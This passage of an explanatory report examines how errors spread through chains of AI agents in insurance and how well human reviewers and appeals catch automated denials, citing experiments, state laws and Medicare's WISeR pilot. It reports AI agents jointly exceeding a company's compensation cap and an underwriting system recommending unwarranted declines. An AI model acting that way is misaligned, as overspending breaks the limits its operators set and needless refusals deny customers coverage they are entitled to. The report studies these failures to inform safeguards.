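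How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two of the frameworks, a central agent gave out work and collected the results. An error that began with that agent reached the whole team, while an error that began with one of the others reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. An insurer that can't check every agent should start with any agent that supplies all the others, such as Keller's document reader.

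Delay also made correction harder. In one workflow, one round of work already relied on the error when Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step, and 3.9 rounds did when they intervened at the sixth.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of an error in material that all the agents share with the effect of an error that only one agent receives. The study tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a straight chain, a vote and a debate, on questions that required facts from several documents. When the shared material contained a factual error, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

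Keller's application is shared material, so adding agents or letting them vote would do little to correct her roof year.

Yu and colleagues mainly aim to predict how far an error will spread without testing every possible chain. They measure how each agent responds to errors in its input, then combine those measurements based on which agents pass work to which. For a straight chain with one kind of error, they multiply the measurements. Suppose the first agent passes on 90% of the change that an error makes, the second passes on 50%, and the third increases the change it receives by 20%. The final output will show 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.2, or 54%, of the original change. The full method also handles several kinds of error at once and chains that branch or loop.

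The predictions ranked test conditions well by how strongly each responded to errors. The average correlation between the predicted and measured rankings was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a method that estimated the final effect directly from the original error. Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, with 1,500 questions from ten sets of material. Correlations there averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and the predicted size of an effect was sometimes far off. An insurer could therefore use such a method to decide which agent to check first, but not to forecast how many claims will go wrong.

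### Errors that nobody planted

Agents also create errors when they pass on correct information. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated office work with ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one simulation, a finance manager says in a meeting that she is inclined to support a discount, but the pricing committee has not approved it. Agents turn the meeting into a summary, a record in a customer database, a sales forecast and an email to the customer.

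In 38 of 150 runs, the email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. Only 3 of 146 summaries got the decision wrong, compared with 43 of 150 database records. But 137 of the summaries had already misstated how certain the information was. A database field such as "status" then cannot easily record that one manager likes the idea but the committee has yet to decide. Similarly, a request that includes only one diagnosis code omits the other possible causes on a doctor's list.

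Wrong information appeared at a handoff in 96 cases, and later steps kept it from reaching the customer in 60 of them. In insurance, the equivalent of the other 36 might be a letter promising a payment that an adjuster had only said was likely.

In another simulation, five customer service agents could each give the same customer a small credit, but the company also capped the total. The agents exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, even though each kept to its own limit. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". An insurer could face this problem if separate agents paid for Keller's emergency repairs, her hotel and her furniture, and none of them added up the total.

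Ma and colleagues then changed the workflows but not the models. In 20 new runs of each simulation, all with a single model, the agents never broke the cap, and the email was wrong three times. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an insurer can prevent some of these errors with ordinary controls, such as a running total that every agent must check before it pays.

### A critic for underwriting recommendations

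Roy and Singh tested a reviewer agent on insurance work. Their first agent reads a business's application and the insurer's guidelines, then recommends accepting the application, declining it or referring it to someone else. A second agent, the critic, receives the draft recommendation and its reasoning. Roy and Singh instructed the critic to act as a skeptical reviewer, check every stated fact against the application, and look for broken guidelines. The first agent then revises its recommendation once, and a human underwriter makes the decision. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

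They tried the system on 500 cases from a collection that insurance experts had checked, and compared its recommendations with the experts' decisions.

| Result | Agent alone | Agent with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations, all 500 cases | 92% | 96% |
| Correct in the 100 simple cases | 98% | 99% |
| Correct in the 250 medium cases | 93% | 97% |
| Correct in the 150 complex cases | 85% | 93% |
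| Cases with a hallucination | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risky applications wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |

One hallucination was a claim that a building had a monitored alarm, although the application did not mention one. The critic also caught a contradiction in a restaurant's file: according to the application, the restaurant served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. In 30 further cases with deliberate contradictions, the agent alone detected 13 and the agent with the critic detected 27.

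The critic cut the number of wrong recommendations from about 40 to about 20. It found 87% of genuine problems, and the first agent fixed 91% of the problems the critic raised. If those rates had applied to wrong recommendations, about 32 of the 40 would have been corrected, rather than about 20. The critic may have been better at spotting small unsupported details than at spotting errors that changed a decision. Some revisions may also have made correct recommendations wrong.

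Unnecessary refusals are the more important errors for applicants. Even with the critic, the system recommended declining or restricting coverage without good reason in about 3% of cases. A critic instructed to look for problems could even make such recommendations more likely, and Roy and Singh suggest adjusting its strictness.

The test can't show whether the system is better or worse than human underwriters, because the experts' decisions served as the right answers and so scored 100% by definition. The critic added about five minutes and $0.26 to each case, which seems worthwhile for halving the errors.

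Much of the critic's success probably came from having access to the application and the guidelines. The reviewer in Singh and Pawar's chain had no access to the filings.

### Why agents built on the same model share errors

Neither agent in the underwriting test noticed that a daycare center on one property triggered a special rule. When two agents run on the same model, they have the same training and therefore many of the same gaps. Instructions to act as a critic change what the model looks for, but they don't give it knowledge it lacks. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of policy exclusion, the two agents' errors are correlated, because the model may misread the exclusion both when writing the recommendation and when reviewing it.

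Reid and colleagues distinguish this problem, which they call monoculture collapse, from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. An insurer would need a different remedy for each. Reviewing with a different model may reduce errors that come from shared training. To reduce conformity, the insurer could have the reviewer reach its own conclusion before it sees the draft. Roy and Singh did neither, so their experiment doesn't show whether a critic running on a different model would have noticed the daycare center.

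Using a different model for a second review probably brings a modest benefit. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured what share of the problems found by either of two reviews were found by both. The share was 52.2% when the same model did both reviews and 37% to 46% when different models did. A different model therefore added more new findings, though the comparison leaves out problems that every reviewer missed.

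Switching to a different kind of AI may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, another type of AI judge, made errors on many of the same items. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they used more computation. Shared training or unclear grading criteria could explain this, and the data can't separate the two. In insurance, an ambiguous policy term could likewise mislead every agent that reads it, whichever company built the model.

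Kim and colleagues found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. An insurer choosing a second model may therefore get a less independent check than it expects, even if the two products have different names.

### From planted errors to real claims

Researchers plant errors so that they can count exactly how many survive. But this doesn't show how often errors arise, which an insurer also needs to know. Suppose a document reader gets an important figure wrong in 2% of 10,000 claims, an invented rate. If 60.7% of those 200 errors survive, as in Singh and Pawar's chain without checks, 121 letters will contain a wrong figure, compared with 32 with their checks after each handoff. If the reader were wrong in 0.2% of claims, the numbers would be about 12 and 3. The experiments are much better evidence of the benefit of a check than of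 how many customers would receive a wrong letter.

The planted errors may also differ from real ones. Singh and Pawar did not test changes under 5%, which are harder to notice. Their checks worked on numbers, whereas an insurance claim may depend on whether a leak was "sudden" or "gradual". Other errors would be easier to catch in practice, because customers complain when a payment is obviously too low.

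Roy and Singh used realistic insurance cases, but experts had selected and checked them, and the guidelines came from one insurer. Real applications have missing pages, poor scans and unusual risks. Roy and Singh therefore describe their results as upper bounds on what an insurer should expect. Their results are the most relevant to underwriting, but nobody has yet shown that they hold for claims.

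Stronger models should reduce some of these errors. When Singh and Pawar asked five models to find the planted errors in the researcher's figures without seeing the filings, the weakest found 51.4% and the strongest 87.0%. Most of the models in these experiments have since been surpassed, and newer ones will probably misread fewer documents and overlook fewer contradictions. The 92% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored working alone in late 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what an agent would score now.

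Better models are not always more robust, however. The largest Qwen model in Yu and colleagues' experiments was the most accurate in every arrangement, but its accuracy fell by 21 to 33 percentage points when the shared material was wrong. Among the ten recent models that Ma and colleagues tested, none was the safest in all five simulations. GPT-5.6 Terra misstated the decision on the discount in 2 of 15 emails, but it broke the compensation cap in a third of its runs.

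Even a stronger model can't work out a fact that its documents don't contain, such as the right year for Keller's roof. It might do better if it could search building permits and were instructed to do so before adding an exclusion.

An insurer could get more useful figures from its own records. It could copy a random sample of closed claims, change a roof year or a repair estimate in some of the copies, and run them all through its agents. It could then measure how often the chain catches the wrong inputs in the altered copies. For the unaltered copies, employees could check the agents' output against the original documents to see how often the agents make mistakes of their own.

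## Where people must review automated decisions

Allianz's Project Nemo and the underwriting system that Roy and Singh tested both leave the final decision to an employee. Laws in the US now require this for many health insurance denials. But they mostly specify who must review a denial rather than how, so their value depends on whether the reviewer would notice that the software was wrong.

### What the law asks of the reviewer

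In Medicare Advantage, a health professional must review medical denials, and software must consider the patient's own circumstances. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that guidance from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, also requires the software to account for the treating doctor's recommendations. By these standards, an insurer may consult a forecast like nH Predict's but may not refuse care just because the average patient would have recovered.

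Digital Health Insights' *States are circling common regulatory approaches for AI in prior authorization* (2026) lists nine states that had laws on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026. Georgia enacted one in May. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* also includes Arizona, whose law restricts a medical director's reliance on any outside recommendation.

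| State | What a denial requires | Other duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | A physician or other competent health professional decides | Insurers periodically assess the tool's accuracy |
| Illinois | A "clinical peer" decides | Only a clinical peer may review the appeal |
| Texas | A person oversees any denial by an automated system | The regulator may inspect the system at any time |
| Arizona | The medical director uses independent judgment | |
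| Nebraska | AI can't be the sole basis | |
| Maryland | AI can't be the sole basis | Insurers report denials every quarter and say whether they used AI |
| Washington | A qualified health professional decides | Insurers report how many denials AI assisted |
| Alabama (from October 2026) | The decision rests on the patient's own history and circumstances | Insurers certify each year that they monitor accuracy |
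| Indiana (from July 2026) | A health professional reads the medical record before AI lowers a billing code | Doctors' offices check claims that AI prepares |
| Utah (from January 2027) | A health professional uses judgment "separate from and not dictated by" AI | Insurers disclose their use of AI |
| Georgia (from January 2027) | A licensed provider reviews and approves the denial | |

None of these requirements sets a minimum review time. An insurer could argue that AI is never the "sole basis" for a denial if a doctor signs it, even if the doctor spends only one second on the review. The federal court in the Cigna case rejected a similar argument under California law, but only at an early stage. Utah's and Arizona's wording is harder to satisfy with a signature alone. Indiana's rule is the most concrete because it names the document the reviewer must read.

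Almost all the state laws KFF examined concern medical necessity, so they may not apply when an insurer denies a claim because the plan excludes the service, although a program can misread an exclusion as easily as a medical record. They also don't cover home or car insurance. At least 25 states have issued guidance based on a model bulletin that NAIC adopted in 2023, which applies to every kind of insurance and tells companies to control the risks of AI. But the bulletin leaves the choice of controls largely to the insurer, so it doesn't guarantee that a person would check Ruth Keller's roof year before the system excluded hail damage.

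Many health insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials. The pledge is voluntary, and some companies declined to sign an update a year later, according to Sausser and Rayasam's *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026).

### Employer plans and federal preemption

State protections do not cover most people who get health insurance through work. In a self-insured plan, the employer pays its workers' medical bills and usually hires an insurance company to process them. Federal employee benefits law exempts these plans from most state insurance rules. Two patients in Illinois could therefore have the same company's name on their insurance cards and receive the same denial, but only the one whose employer bought insurance could rely on the clinical-peer rule.

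The federal law requires a "full and fair" review of every claim. KFF notes that no guidance yet explains what this means when AI does some of the reviewing. Employers must also act in their workers' interest and monitor the companies they hire, but workers have so far had no success suing employers over that duty in health plans. The US Department of Labor sued a large claims administrator for allegedly denying claims in bulk without assessing each one. The company settled and agreed to a fund for the affected patients.

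The Trump administration wants to replace many state AI laws with a national standard. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal AI policy. The National Health Law Program explains that an executive order cannot itself override a state law. The administration has asked Congress, which does have that power, to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving general consumer protections in place. In 2025 Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

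KFF considers it an open question whether federal preemption would reach state laws on insurance reviews. Much would depend on the wording of the federal statute. A state rule that a doctor must decide every medical denial, whatever tool the insurer uses, would probably be safer from preemption than one that applies only to AI.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

While states were restricting automated denials, CMS brought AI review into traditional Medicare, the part the government runs itself. Doctors treating its patients had rarely needed prior authorization. In January 2026, CMS began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot started with 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections in the spine and skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

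CMS assigned a technology company to each state. The doctor's office uploads the patient's records to the company's website, and software looks for evidence that the request meets Medicare's criteria. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, usually within three days, and to have a clinician review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician at the company. If they treat the patient without asking first, a clinician reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

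A wrong refusal can affect several bills, because if the company has refused the main procedure, CMS also denies claims for certain related services or takes back what it has already paid for them.

The companies earn money only from refusals. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for a refused request starts from Medicare's average spending on that service in the region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. It pays once per patient for each service and pays nothing if the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal. The company also pays for handling resubmissions.

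The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says companies can receive up to 20% of the savings. Ignoring the discount, a company that gets the full 20% earns $200 for refusing a $1,000 service and nothing for approving it. Low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to records EFF obtained by suing CMS, so a company with poor scores would still get at least $180. An appeal could eliminate the whole payment, but the patient or doctor has to file one. If one in ten wrong refusals is reversed, a company with no quality reduction still earns an average of $180 per wrong refusal.

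CMS has stronger penalties, since it can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot for poor accuracy. The payment terms give the reviewer's employer a financial interest in refusing requests, though they don't prove that any clinician refused a valid one to earn money. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care* explains that Medicare's regular contractors, by contrast, are paid the cost of their reviews.

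### WISeR's first months

*Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) describes a study that compared the pilot states with the rest of the country. Over six months, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer spinal steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports no significant change in services that CMS had planned to include but never did, so prior authorization is the likely cause of the declines.

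The study could not determine whether patients needed the care they didn't get. It also did not separate refused requests from those that doctors decided not to make. The gap between the pilot states and the others narrowed after the first three months.

Approval rates in Texas suggest that the doctors reviewing requests did more than confirm the software's initial results. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that 62% of requests passed on first submission and 84% after physician review, so 22 of every 38 requests that did not pass at first were approved later. Some of the doctors may have had additional records by then. In Oklahoma, the contractor Humata Health reports an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. That figure excludes requests that Humata considers unsupported, so it isn't an approval rate for all requests.

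The number of refusals is uncertain. EFF says two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026), which also cites the released records, reports 5,944 refusals by two companies over the same length of time. According to EFF, Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington, refused more requests than it approved.

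KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) describes refusals that contradicted the patient's file. James Webb, an Oklahoma radiologist, wrote four times that a patient had no numbness, but the refusal cited numbness as a reason against the operation. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck, but the refusal was about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that AI invented or garbled these details, while Humata's chief executive says he hasn't heard of any such errors. A tired clinician could also have made the mistakes. But if the companies followed CMS's rules, a clinician reviewed each refusal and either introduced the error or missed it.

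CMS also found problems in the steps around the review. It wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. It told New Jersey's contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, and told Arizona's contractor that the company had sent no decision letters. It also asked Virtix about blank or incomplete ones. A doctor who receives a blank letter can't tell what to correct, however carefully someone reviewed the request. New Jersey's contractor accepted responsibility for its backlog, and Arizona's said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. Hanson notes that CMS's letters don't show whether patients lost care they needed.

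The WISeR pilot's future is uncertain. In May 2026 the US Government Accountability Office concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice creating the pilot to Congress before it took effect. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the health department replied that the pilot does not change anyone's rights or Medicare's coverage rules. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had already approved a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead expires on December 11, 2026.

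### Whether reviewers catch a tool's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. The best medical experiments on it concern diagnosis, but the task is similar to reviewing an automated insurance decision, because in both a person studies a case and sees a recommendation that may be wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of cancer risk. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced group chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group was less affected, but its accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

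Explaining a model's output may not help reviewers much in catching its errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, and a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model reduced the loss to 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

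Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues studied 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI. Those who saw correct advice from a language model scored about 85%, while those whose advice contained errors in half the cases scored about 73%.

People can also trust a tool too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment, so access to good predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. An insurer therefore has to measure how much its own reviewers defer to its tool, rather than assume it.

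None of these experiments tested claims reviewers, who may behave differently. Checking a file against written criteria is less ambiguous than reading a mammogram, so mistakes should be easier to spot. But a reviewer with hundreds of files and a deadline has more reason to accept an automated recommendation than a volunteer in a study does.

### What makes a review independent

A reviewer should read the evidence before seeing the recommendation. If Webb's reviewer had started with the notes, they would have read four times that the patient had no numbness. A reviewer who started with a draft refusal that cited numbness might have looked only for a mention of the word.

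Reviewers decide differently when they record their own opinion before seeing the automated one. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own opinion first were less likely to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an opinion first therefore makes the review more independent but not necessarily more accurate. This is still useful for denials, because the insurer can use disagreements to identify cases that need another look.

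The reviewer also needs the original documents and enough time to read them. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) reports that a file can run to hundreds of pages, often scanned or faxed, and that clinical review can take tens of minutes. A summary is quicker to read, but if the same program wrote both the summary and the recommendation, both may contain the same error.

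Managers must not judge reviewers by how often they agree with the tool. naviHealth allegedly set a target that tied employees' performance to nH Predict's forecasts, which would have made disagreeing risky even for someone who had read the whole file. A target for files per hour can have the same effect, because agreeing usually takes less time than explaining why the tool is wrong.

The rate at which reviewers overturn the tool's recommendations is hard to interpret by itself, because a rate of 1% could mean that the tool is nearly always right or that nobody is checking. To find out which, an insurer could add files with known errors to each reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer catches. It could also hide the tool's recommendation from reviewers in a random sample of real cases, and compare those decisions with the ones they make when they can see it.

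### What careful review costs

If a program proposes 10,000 denials, reviewing each for ten minutes takes 1,667 hours, or about ten months of full-time work for one person. At 1.2 seconds each, the average in Cigna's records, the reviews take 3.3 hours. At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, the ten-minute reviews cost $250,000, or $25 per denial, and the 1.2-second reviews cost $500 in total.

The benefit depends on how many mistakes the reviewers find. Suppose 500 of the proposed denials are wrong.

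| Type of review | Hours | Wrong denials caught | Cost per wrong denial caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds each | 3.3 | Close to 0 | Not meaningful |
| Ten minutes each, reviewers catch 20% | 1,667 | 100 | $2,500 |
| Ten minutes each, reviewers catch 80% | 1,667 | 400 | $625 |

The 20% and 80% are round numbers similar to the mammogram results for wrong and right advice, respectively. With numbers like these, an insurer that pays for ten minutes of a doctor's time can waste most of it by letting the doctor see the tool's answer first.

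A price of $625 is low for preventing the wrongful end of a nursing-home stay, but it is several times the cost of a vitamin D test. The insurer would often do better to pay for a cheap test than to spend $25 reviewing a denial that might be wrong. Cigna's estimated saving of $135 on each denied nerve test would have covered a ten-minute review at this rate, but not an hour-long one.

### Approve automatically, deny only after review

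Many insurers say they already let software approve a request but allow only a person to deny it. This reserves expensive human review for the decisions where a mistake would hurt the customer most.

Selvaraj and colleagues describe such a system at Anterior, where they work. It recommends approval or sends the case to a person, but never recommends denial. In 7,166 real cases, it disagreed with trained nurses about 6% of the time. That figure includes both wrong approvals and unnecessary referrals, assuming the nurses were right. It may understate the errors if the nurses could see the system's recommendation.

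Wrong approvals raise everyone's premiums and can harm patients, since an unnecessary operation has risks of its own. CMS has good reason to worry about some of the services in WISeR, such as skin substitutes, on which Medicare's spending rose by nearly 700% in two years. Dishonest clinics would also soon learn what a program approves automatically.

But reviewing every approval is expensive too. Suppose software approves 8,000 requests for a $1,000 service, and 3% of those approvals are wrong. The mistakes cost the insurer $240,000. Reviewing all 8,000 approvals for ten minutes each would cost $200,000, and reviewers who caught 80% of the mistakes would save $192,000, so the insurer would lose $8,000. The same reviews would save only $38,400 for a $200 service, but $960,000 for a $5,000 service. An insurer can therefore approve cheap, safe services automatically and have people check expensive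 or dangerous ones. Reviewing a random 5% of the automatic approvals would take about 67 hours and would show whether the error rate was rising.

CMS accepts some wrong approvals to save time. Since June 2026, providers with an average approval rate of at least 80% have received a one-year exemption from WISeR review, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026). A clinic that just met this threshold had a fifth of its requests refused, and similar requests will go through without review.

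Human review also causes delay. Sixteen Washington hospitals said in an April survey that approval under WISeR took four to eight weeks, for procedures they had previously completed in about two. Some of that delay came from unfinished software and missing letters, which better preparation could have avoided. The rest depends on having enough reviewers. A rule that approves any request still waiting at the deadline would give the insurer a reason to hire enough of them. Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, planned something similar before the launch, telling CMS it would approve every request until its software was ready. This protects patients from delay, but it also means paying for any unnecessary care requested in the meantime.

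People make mistakes too, and as AI improves, a program may well be more accurate than the person checking it. This is the hardest objection to human review, but it is also a reason to use both a program and a person. An insurer could deny a request only if the program and an independent reviewer both found that it failed the criteria. As with the two fraud screens, the insurer would reject far fewer valid requests if the two seldom made the same mistakes, but it would also approve more requests that it should have refused. A program could also check denials first made by a person and send back those that seem wrong.

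Even with this rule, the program can harm customers, because it determines who gets an immediate answer and who must wait. The State Farm plaintiffs object to this kind of sorting. Anterior's error rates were similar for men and women and for younger and older adults, but only 920 files recorded the patient's race, too few to determine whether errors were more common for some racial groups. Insurers can also reduce what they pay without a formal denial, by lowering a billing code or adding an exclusion, so the rule has to cover every adverse decision to protect customers.

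### Where to put a person in a chain of agents

The earliest check caught the most errors in Singh and Pawar's experiment, but few insurers could afford to have a person check every file at that point. A program can check them instead, for instance by comparing the year listed for each roof with building permits.

A person is most useful just before the first decision that would leave the customer worse off. Suppose an insurer's agents process 10,000 home applications, record the wrong roof year in 200, and propose 1,000 hail exclusions, 30 of them because of a wrong year. At ten minutes each, reviewing every application would take 1,667 hours, while reviewing only the proposed exclusions would take 167 hours and could catch all 30 errors. The other 170 wrong years would stay in the files, and some could trigger an exclusion at a later renewal, so the insurer also needs the automatic comparison.

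The reviewer would also need the building permits, since checking Keller's application alone would only confirm the wrong year. If the insurer delayed the review until she filed a claim, the reviewer would check whether the exclusion applied and find that it did.

The timing of human review matters even more when a decision is hard to undo. An insurer that underpays for a roof can send the rest of the money later, but a patient who leaves a nursing home too early may fall before anyone corrects the mistake. So an automated agent that manages such stays should not be able to send a notice ending coverage until a clinician has read the patient's current records.

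## Appeals as a way to find and correct errors

When a reviewer misses a mistake, the customer is the next person who could catch it. She may know things that nobody at the insurer knows, such as when she replaced her roof or whether she lives alone. But she has to realize that something is wrong, find the right procedure and use it in time.

### Routes and deadlines

The procedure depends on the type of insurance and on the decision.

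| Decision | First step | Customer's deadline | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private health plan denies care or payment | Internal appeal to the plan | 180 days | External review, within four months |
| A Medicare Advantage plan refuses a request | Appeal to the plan | 65 days | Automatic independent review |
| A Medicare Advantage plan ends a nursing-home stay | Fast appeal to an outside organization | Noon on the day before coverage ends | A second review, then a judge |
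| A consumer report contains an error | Dispute with the company that issued it | None | Complaint to a regulator, or a lawsuit |
| An insurer won't renew a home policy | Complaint to the insurer or the state regulator | In practice, the day the policy ends | Another insurer, or a lawsuit |

A private health plan generally has 30 days to decide an internal appeal about future care, 60 days if the patient has already had the care, and 72 hours if the case is urgent. An external reviewer normally has 45 days, and the plan must accept the decision. External review mainly covers disputes that involve medical judgment, so a patient whose plan excludes a service may not qualify.

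Under the federal rules for "full and fair" review in employer plans, the person deciding an appeal can't be the one who made the first decision, or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to that decision. If the dispute is medical, the plan must consult a health professional who had no part in the denial. The patient can also get free copies of the documents relevant to her claim. According to KFF, Congress later based internal appeals in other private plans on these rules. However, the rules were written for human reviewers and don't stop the new health professional from relying on the same program's summary.

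In Medicare Advantage, a plan that upholds its own denial must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. Further appeals go to an administrative law judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council, then a federal court, though the Humana plaintiffs were allowed to sue without finishing these stages. Nursing-home patients using the fast appeal have much less time. The notice may arrive only two days before coverage ends, so they may have about a day to decide whether to appeal.

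The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs disputes over consumer reports. An insurer that refuses someone coverage or charges them more because of a report must name the company that supplied it, and the person then has 60 days to request a free copy. If they dispute an entry, the reporting company usually has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify.

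Homeowners have the weakest appeal procedure, with no equivalent of the independent medical reviewer. A state regulator can ask an insurer to explain a non-renewal and check whether it followed the law, but usually can't make it keep a customer it may lawfully drop. California requires 75 days' notice, which gives homeowners time to dispute an old photograph or, where the insurer allows it, repair the roof.

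### How often people appeal, and how often they win

The best figures come from health insurance, and they vary widely by type of plan. The table combines three KFF analyses of federal data and insurers' own reports: *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Medicaid is public coverage for people with low incomes, and private insurers often manage it. The Marketplace sells individual policies under the Affordable Care Act (ACA).

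| Plan and type of decision | Denials appealed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorization, 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
| Marketplace, prior authorization, 2025 | Not reported | 43% |
| Marketplace, claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | About 34% |
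| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Self-insured employer plans | No public data | No public data |

The two Medicare Advantage overturn rates aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that patients' chances of winning an appeal fell in 2025. The 2025 figure covers only standard, non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrollment. The 2024 figure includes partial reversals, such as when an insurer approves some of the therapy sessions it had refused.

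Patients appealed at least 262,982 of the about 85 million in-network Marketplace claims that insurers denied, but many of those denials were not ones a patient would need to appeal. If a clinic corrects a mistake by filing a new claim, the old one can still count as denied even after the insurer pays. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as duplicate or incomplete claims, and only 5% concerned medical necessity.

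Very few disputes reach external review. Marketplace patients filed at least 5,881 external appeals in 2024, about one for every 14,000 denied claims. But independent reviewers in California, New York, Oregon and Washington overturned 46% of 51,236 denials between 2019 and 2023, according to Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*.

### The 90% and 0.2% figures

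The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, and that the company keeps using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Patients suing Humana over the same program make similar allegations. JD Supra, a legal news site, explains that the 90% in the Humana suit is the share of appeals that succeeded. That share is an error rate only for the denials that people appealed, and only if every reversal corrected a mistake.

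The numbers also come from different groups of people. The 0.2% comes from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, which covers people who buy their own insurance, most of them under 65. Those patients won about 41% of their appeals. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) cites the same source.

Suppose both numbers were right for nH Predict anyway. Of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. The insurer would have made 180 mistakes (0.18%) if every unappealed denial was correct, and 99,980 (99.98%) if every one was wrong. The two numbers together therefore barely narrow the range of possible error rates.

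*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the federal health department's inspector general, examined 19 companies' decisions from June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of denials for admission to a skilled nursing facility, and the companies reversed 95% of the appealed denials. The overturn rate was 97% for denials that naviHealth issued. UnitedHealth's own rate was 99.7%, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

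These results make the plaintiffs' 90% look plausible and their 0.2% look far too low. The same arithmetic now gives a more useful minimum:

| Figures used | Appealed, per 100,000 denials | Reversed | Lowest possible share of wrong denials | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict complaints | 200 | 180 | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 11,500 | 9,281 | 9.3% | 97.8% |
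| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18,000 | 17,100 | 17.1% | 99.1% |

If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least one in six nursing-facility denials was wrong, which is serious even if every other denial was correct.

naviHealth's 97% figure is weaker evidence about nH Predict. Like the Senate's figures, it covers requests for admission, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for these the year before. If so, something other than the program led to those reversals.

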